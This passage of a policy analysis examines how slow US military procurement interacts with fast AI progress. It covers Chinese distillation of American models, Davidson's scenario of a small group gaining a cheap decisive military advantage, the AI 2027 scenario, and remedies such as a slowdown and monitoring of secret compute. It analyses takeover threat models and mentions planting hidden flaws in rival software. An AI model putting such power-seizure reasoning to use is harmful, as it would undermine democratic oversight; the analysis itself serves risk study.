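Chinese military researchers also use American models for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters found the practice in a review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). One PLA unit could not use an outside model for classified work, so it had GPT-3.5 write short descriptions of computer code and trained a Chinese model on them. That model could then run inside military networks.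 *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ* (Головне в Україні, in Ukrainian) describes how other researchers shrank an image model so that a drone could carry it and keep analysing video after losing contact. Distillation passes on only some of the stronger model's abilities, but those may be enough for the PLA when the task is narrow and the computer is small.

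### Which delays are American

The two-year wait for money seems to be the most distinctively American delay. Ukraine eliminated it by giving money to units, and the PLA appears able to start small projects quickly, although the length of its budget process isn't public. Long approvals for simple equipment are also avoidable, as Ukraine and Sweden both showed.

Militaries in general struggle with poor data and with knowing when to trust an AI, and neither the Pentagon nor the PLA can solve these problems by rewriting its procurement rules. Ukraine and the United States both depend on Chinese parts. China makes the parts but has few commanders with combat experience. Ukraine could let unit commanders choose their drones because it trusted them to know what worked, and a leadership that distrusts its officers will find this much harder to copy.

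### Is it an arms race or a competition in adoption?

Scharre argues that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race. Academics use that term for two countries that drive each other to unusually high defence spending, and a Bloomberg estimate put AI at only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre thinks both countries will have roughly the same technology, with a gap of perhaps six to 12 months between their best laboratories. He put the US military at least five years behind the frontier and possibly ten, so a one-year lead would matter little compared with which military learns to use AI first.

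The Cipher Brief makes the same case and cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. It also quotes a security researcher who warns that China has models it hasn't released, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

The argument can be put as a sum. The American military's advantage in the age of its AI is

laboratory lead − (American adoption lag − Chinese adoption lag)

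If American laboratories lead by seven months, and the US military takes 60 months to adopt a model while the PLA takes 48, the US military's net lead is 7 − (60 − 48) = −5 months. Chinese forces would then be using AI five months more advanced than that of American forces.

The American laboratories' lead matters more if the US military adopts new models quickly. Scharre gave the interview in October 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. Google has since put one model on that site on the day of its public release, and others within four months. If the US military adopted models three months after their release, the PLA would still be four months behind even if it adopted every Chinese model instantly. Scharre's estimate of five to ten years remains plausible for drones and for new ways of fighting, but for office work and some kinds of analysis, the laboratories' lead now matters more than he allowed.

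If both countries sharply increased their AI spending in response to each other, that would count against Scharre's claim that this is no arms race. Public figures can't yet rule that out. Bloomberg's estimate was already a couple of years old when he cited it, and the Pentagon has since requested billions of dollars for computing power and Maven. China's classified spending is unknown. Spending may also be a poor test, because copying software costs little. Two militaries could race by cutting back on testing and human control while spending little. Scharre does fear an "arms race in speed", in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other might.

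The claim that adoption matters most would be doubtful if the side with better models kept winning despite adopting them more slowly. This is most likely to happen in cyber operations. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there, since an attack on a computer network needs no factories, fuel or trained infantry. A small team with the best model might break into an enemy's networks while the rest of its military still used software that was several years old.

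## What follows if AI progress outruns procurement

The same delay in buying equipment does more harm when technology changes faster. In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, considers an extreme case in which AI makes technology advance 30 times as fast as it has in recent history. A military that takes three years to buy equipment would then field technology that is behind by the equivalent of 90 years of progress at the recent pace, which Davidson rounds up to 100. A private company or a small group of officials with the latest technology might defeat the entire US military for about $10 billion, a hundredth of what the military spends in a year.

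### The argument and the arithmetic

Davidson's conclusion needs four premises:

1. AI speeds up technological progress about thirtyfold, including progress in weapons.
2. The military still takes about three years to buy new technology.
3. A small group can build weapons with current technology without suffering the same delay.
4. A lead of 30 to 100 years is enough to win with a hundredth of the money.

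Multiplying the delay by the speed-up shows how far behind a military would be, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| Delay | Progress 3 times as fast | Progress 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 30 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| One year | 3 years | 30 years |
| Three years | 9 years | 90 years |

Ukraine often approves a drone in two weeks, and the Pentagon's target for new AI models is 30 days. If AI advances at three times its recent pace, even the three-year delay leaves a military only nine years behind, measured in progress at the recent pace, which is uncomfortable but familiar. The alarming figures all combine a very large speed-up with a delay of a year or more.

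The multiplication is also correct only if progress ran at the higher speed for the whole delay. If the acceleration began only a year ago, equipment ordered three years ago is 32 years behind, 2 from the years at normal speed and 30 from the year since. A military would therefore have some time to react before the gap reached 90 years.

*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar calculation. It considers a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would be 50 years more advanced than it was once expected to be when that submarine retired. The example shows a problem that Davidson leaves out, which is that a navy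 keeps submarines for decades and so would own a lot of outdated equipment even if it could buy new equipment instantly.

### Would weapons technology advance thirtyfold?

AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person speeds up research by much less than that. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project imagines that by March 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, all working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because research has many bottlenecks besides coding. Its overall progress is twice as fast, because that also depends on the supply of chips. By September its algorithms improve 50 times as fast, but this is still AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

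Weapons need materials, wind tunnels and test ranges as well. Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that these will become the scarce inputs once intelligence is plentiful. Suppose that physical work takes a tenth of the time needed to develop a weapon and AI can't speed it up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would be only

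1 / 0.1 = 10

times as fast. For a thirtyfold speed-up, the physical work must take no more than about 3% of the time, unless robots speed it up too. The Fire Scout helicopter spent six years between its first flight and its clearance for operations, so 3% looks far too low for complicated hardware today.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects robots to transform factories. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a more than tenfold speed-up. Pruet and colleagues find very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. Davidson's figure is therefore a high-end guess, but his argument would still hold with a lower one, because at ten times the recent pace, a three-year delay still puts a military 30 years behind.

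Progress is also unlikely to speed up evenly. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, calls AI "spiky" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, meaning that it advances quickly in some areas and slowly in others. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive like the Messiah and sweep everything else away. If he is right, a military could be decades behind in finding software flaws but hardly behind in ship engines, so no single number would describe its lag.

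### Would the delay stay at three years?

Davidson bases his assumption of slow military adoption on what people in Washington have told him. Measured delays vary too widely for one figure to represent them. One Google model reached GenAI.mil on the day of its public release, while the most expensive weapon programmes take about 12 years. A three-year delay is close to the 39 months for the helicopter maintenance tool described earlier, which had to wait for a new budget.

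AI might shorten the time procurement takes. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes Project ARIA, which includes AI agents meant to automate the budget process. The Pentagon is also piloting the use of AI to speed up contracting, according to MeriTalk.

The helicopter example suggests how much such tools could achieve. Getting the money took 26 months, and the contract, security approval, testing and training took 13. If AI made all of the later steps ten times as fast, the total would fall to

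26 + 1.3 = 27.3 months

which at thirty times the recent pace is still a gap of 68 years. If the service already had the money, the delay would be 1.3 months and the gap just over three years. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether Congress and the Pentagon provide flexible funds in advance. An AI agent can draft a budget request in minutes, but it can't make Congress vote earlier.

Congress can move quickly in a crisis, as it did when it approved $40 billion three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it would have no such warning if a company kept its lead in AI secret, and even with enough money, the military would still have to train people.

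Danzig believes the real difficulty is absorbing the technology. He told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". In the ChinaTalk interview he recalls that his law firm first saw the personal computer as a better tool for word processing, and he thinks the military makes the same mistake when it uses AI only to help a pilot or an analyst do an existing job. Companies that fail to adapt go out of business, but countries don't set up competing navies and let most of them fail. Danzig's remedy is for determined civilian leaders to work in partnership with open-minded officers.

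Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, described the same habit in that interview. Officials would agree that AI was a very big deal and then suggest that it might make some process 30% faster within 18 months. If procurement became 30% faster, a three-year delay would shrink to 2.3 years. With progress running at 30 times the recent pace, the equipment would still be the equivalent of 69 years out of date. Assuming a fixed delay is too pessimistic, but the speedup these officials had in mind would hardly change Davidson's result.

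### Could a small group build the weapons?

A leading AI company could probably afford $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

A rogue group could ignore the budget calendar, the competition rules and the safety reviews, but it would still need factories to make the weapons and tests to find out whether they worked. Lavelle gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter. After pilots reported that the early version had poor range and performed badly at altitude, engineers fitted a different engine and the aircraft became a success. A secret group would have no pilots in combat to report such faults, so it might not discover them until the day of its attack.

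Its own production would also take time. Even the LUCAS attack drone, a copy of a proven design, took the better part of a year to reach combat. If a rogue group took one year and the military took three, the group's lead at thirty times the recent pace would be

(3 − 1) × 30 = 60 years

instead of 90. That is still enormous. But progress in weapons could run at that pace only if laboratories and factories had become extraordinarily fast, and whoever owned them would no longer be a small group. The government would presumably know where they were.

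Cyber weapons, which need no factory, are the main exception, so Davidson's argument is more convincing for hacking than for an army of robots.

The argument also applies better to a rival state than to a rogue company, since a state already has factories, test ranges and soldiers. In the earlier US-China example, American laboratories led by seven months, but slower adoption left American forces five months behind. If progress became 30 times as fast and those delays stayed the same, the five-month gap would equal 12.5 years of progress at the original pace. If both militaries were equally slow to adopt, the delay would give neither an advantage.

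### Does a technical lead win wars?

Aschenbrenner's case for decisive advantage begins with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had time to dig in. An American-led coalition with no clear advantage in numbers defeated them in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and the Iraqis more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and stealth. If technology advanced at 30 times the recent pace, a lead of that size would take eight to 12 months to build.

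The war is good evidence that a lead of a few decades can be decisive, but it does little to show that such a lead can be cheap. The coalition's members spent far more on their forces than Iraq did, and they fielded an army of similar size rather than one a hundredth as large. Better weapons have also often cost more. A P-51 cost about $50,000 in 1945, less than $1 million in today's money, while an F-35 costs more than $80 million. Aschenbrenner himself expects the winner to have "billions of drones". Even at $500 each, a billion drones would cost $500 billion, or 50 times Davidson's budget.

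Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the lead would be decisive. Weisiger points out that opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose some of the time. Germany beat France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies, who could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. AI might have found the best available plan, but it would still have been a gamble.

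Weisiger also expects every new weapon to provoke a countermeasure. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jammers and nets. A side that used advanced AI on the battlefield would keep losing equipment, so the rate of resupply would limit its advantage. Recent wars support both points well, but both assume that the other side can respond in time. Ukraine can approve a countermeasure within weeks. A military that took three years would be responding to a weapon that had long since changed, unless the countermeasure was as simple as a net. On countermeasures, Weisiger and Davidson disagree mainly about how fast the weaker side can adapt.

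Weisiger's other main objection is that no sensible leader would try to disarm a nuclear power, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could change this. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

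An attacker would need almost complete success. Suppose that new technology gave it a 95% chance of destroying each of 12 submarines at sea, with each attempt independent of the others. The chance of destroying all 12 would be

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

which leaves a 46% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. Independence is a generous assumption for the defender, because a sensor that can find one submarine can probably find the rest. But the attacker would also have to trust a sensor that nobody had ever used in a war. Weisiger's claim fits the technology of 2025 well. Nobody can say whether it would hold after another 90 years of progress.

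Nuclear weapons would be much less useful against the people Davidson is worried about. The US government could not credibly threaten to bomb an American company's headquarters, let alone a faction inside its own ministries. Such a group would have more trouble with another of Weisiger's limits, that winning battles doesn't make people obey. The United States had far more military power than it needed in Iraq and Afghanistan but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Aschenbrenner thinks that robotic soldiers and police loyal to one leader could remove this limit. That would take millions of robots, which would again require factories and far more than $10 billion.

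Weisiger and Danzig both expect AI to bring real advantages in cyber warfare. But Weisiger notes that even superhuman hackers have no reliable way into systems that are cut off from other networks, and that Russia has not managed to disable Ukrainian society with cyberattacks. Danzig calls the first mover's advantage significant but perishable. Whoever gets the best model first can repair its own software and plant hidden flaws in an opponent's, but the opponent eventually catches up. A military that adopts AI slowly would give the first mover longer to exploit this advantage, and getting an equally good model later wouldn't remove the flaws already planted in its software.

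### The Pentagon in AI 2027

Aschenbrenner and Davidson describe what a lead might do. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, also imagines how the Pentagon would behave while the lead was growing. In late 2026 of the scenario, the defence department begins contracting with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, "but integration is slow due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". A note specifies that the contract is an other transaction agreement with a high-priority rating, though the AI Futures Project says it chose this arrangement only to be concrete.

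AI 2027 describes a scenario in which OpenBrain, a fictional company, shows the US government a model in February 2027 that is almost as good as the best human hackers. The Pentagon sees a critical advantage in running thousands of copies at once, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract, but too late to stop China from stealing the model. In May, everyone working on OpenBrain's models is required to get a security clearance within two months, and most do. By August, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 25 times as fast as they would without AI. Defence officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", but the military hasn't yet put the latest models into its command networks.

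The OpenBrain scenario is fiction, so it can't confirm that the military would be slow to adopt AI. The real Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, more than a year before the fictional one did, and was using Claude for targeting by February 2026. The scenario is more useful for distinguishing what the military knows about AI from what it has adopted. Ten people from the defence department are in the small group that knows what OpenBrain's best model can do, months before any unit could use it.

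### If the government builds the system itself

A government that builds the most advanced AI itself doesn't have to buy it. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop at which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated how likely this is for an AI that speeds up research on algorithms and new model designs tenfold. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model, so buying a model that a company had already trained didn't count.

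The participants gave a probability of 34%, assuming that such an AI first appears in the United States by 2035. Their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%.

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government leads a group of laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor builds the system for it | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| The government nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
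| The government legally compels a company | 3% |
| Total | 34% |

On average, the experts put the chance of a government project at 40% and the forecasters put it at 28%. Metaculus gave only 13%, though for a different milestone. Participants also saw data on 35 earlier American innovations, in which the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. The answer therefore depends a lot on which group one thinks advanced AI belongs to. Discussion barely changed anyone's mind. With 11 participants and a wide interval, the result is mainly a reason not to treat either outcome as certain.

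If the government did lead the project, participants put a 46% chance on the military or the intelligence agencies controlling it. The chance that they would control the first such system is therefore about

0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16

or one in six. Even then, ownership would save less time than one might expect. In the helicopter example, the contract took four of the 39 months. A model built by the government would still need security approval, testing and trained users before ordinary units could rely on it.

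A government project would make it less likely that a private company alone had the best technology. It could also worsen Davidson's other danger, because a few officials might have access to a system that Congress and most of the armed forces barely knew about.

### Faster procurement, slower AI or closer monitoring

Davidson offers three remedies, and the first is to make procurement dramatically faster, probably by automating it. To be no more outdated at thirty times the recent pace than a three-year delay makes it now, a military would have to cut the delay to

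3 years / 30 ≈ 5 weeks

The Pentagon's 30-day target would be just about fast enough, but it applies only to AI models. Congress has shown some interest in going further. A draft of the 2027 defence act from the House Armed Services Committee includes sections on budgeting for software and on rapidly deploying AI models.

Faster procurement would leave less time for checking. At that pace, 15 years of progress would happen during six months of testing, so commanders would be under great pressure to skip the tests. The US military is already inclined to expect too much of new technology. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes this to a "can-do" culture, competition between the services, and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding, among other causes. Davidson admits that many people concerned about AI safety would rather delay military AI than hurry it. Automation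 is also risky because if the same model wrote the requirement, compared the bids and analysed the tests, one flaw in it could corrupt every step.

Slowing AI development until procurement is both fast and safe would leave time for checking. If AI advanced at three times its recent pace, a three-year procurement delay would put the military behind by nine years of progress at the recent pace, rather than the 90 years it would be if AI advanced 30 times as fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman also backed a slowdown. The administration opposes one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called it "unilateral disarmament" (MeriTalk). Scott Kupor, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries, according to MeriTalk's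 *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If only American companies slowed down, the US military might be less far behind American laboratories but further behind Chinese ones.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could solve this, because each side would fear that the other was about to race ahead to superintelligence. He would rather have the United States build up a lead and use some of it for safety work. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a narrower approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would decide in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. If companies crossed that threshold, it would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. This suits Davidson's problem unusually well, because it would slow the frontier while helping users catch up. But Fist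 and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and they recommend developing better technology for verifying agreements before anyone relies on one. A slowdown would also have to cover research inside the companies, because if they only released their models later, their private lead over the military would grow.

The remaining remedy is to watch for anyone secretly building weapons. This delays nothing and should work quite well for large factories and data centres, which need land, electricity and chips, but it would work badly for software. Pruet and colleagues warn that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre. Monitoring thorough enough to catch them would intrude on many legitimate companies and give a lot of power to whoever ran it. If the danger came from a group of officials, they might be running the monitoring.

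None of the remedies is enough alone. Flexible money and standing security approvals are the safest place to start, because they cut waiting time without cutting tests and would be worth having even if AI progress never sped up. Monitoring large facilities is also fairly cheap. A slowdown would do the most if progress became 30 times as fast, but it depends on cooperation that neither government has agreed to.

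### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for AI more advanced than anything that exists. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the defence secretary to set up a steering committee for this work by 1 April 2026. An earlier bill had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-highest officers of the services and the officials in charge of procurement, research, intelligence and finance. Officials this senior could shorten many of the delays Davidson describes if they made time for the work.

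The committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI that approaches or reaches AGI
- analyse where AI technology is heading, including the computing infrastructure it will need
- assess how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI, and find ways to defend against it
- study how such AI would affect military networks, doctrine, training and commanders
- produce a strategy with safeguards against misuse, ways for people to override the AI, estimates of the money and staff required, and measurable goals.

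The list covers faster adoption and foreign rivals, but it doesn't mention a domestic company or a faction inside the government that gets ahead of the armed forces. The safeguards against misuse, which concern the department's own AI, come closest to addressing this.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced any meetings, though the committee may have met privately. Even if it started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates with less authority, who may write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders will be able to judge some of the work.

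Individual members of Congress have tried to speed up the work. In a March 2026 letter, published by his office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks requested a briefing within 60 days. He wanted the committee to ask whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States could detect secret Chinese data centres from their power use, cooling and chip purchases. The same methods might help find a secret project in the United States, though Banks didn't raise that.

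In June, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed a more permanent effort. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's AI chief, with war games, emergency plans and staff on exchange at AI laboratories. It would also have the department assess whether to run its own secure project to build AGI. The workshop put the chance of such a project at about one in three for the government as a whole.

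The steering committee's report will come too late for the 2028 budget request, which normally reaches Congress in February, so any new programme it recommends would ordinarily have to wait for the 2029 budget. That money becomes available in October 2028 at the earliest, 20 months after the report and a month before Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The committee will have expired by then, on 31 December 2027. The Pentagon could start sooner with money from existing programmes, and it will have many more annual budgets to prepare if the expert panel's later dates are right.
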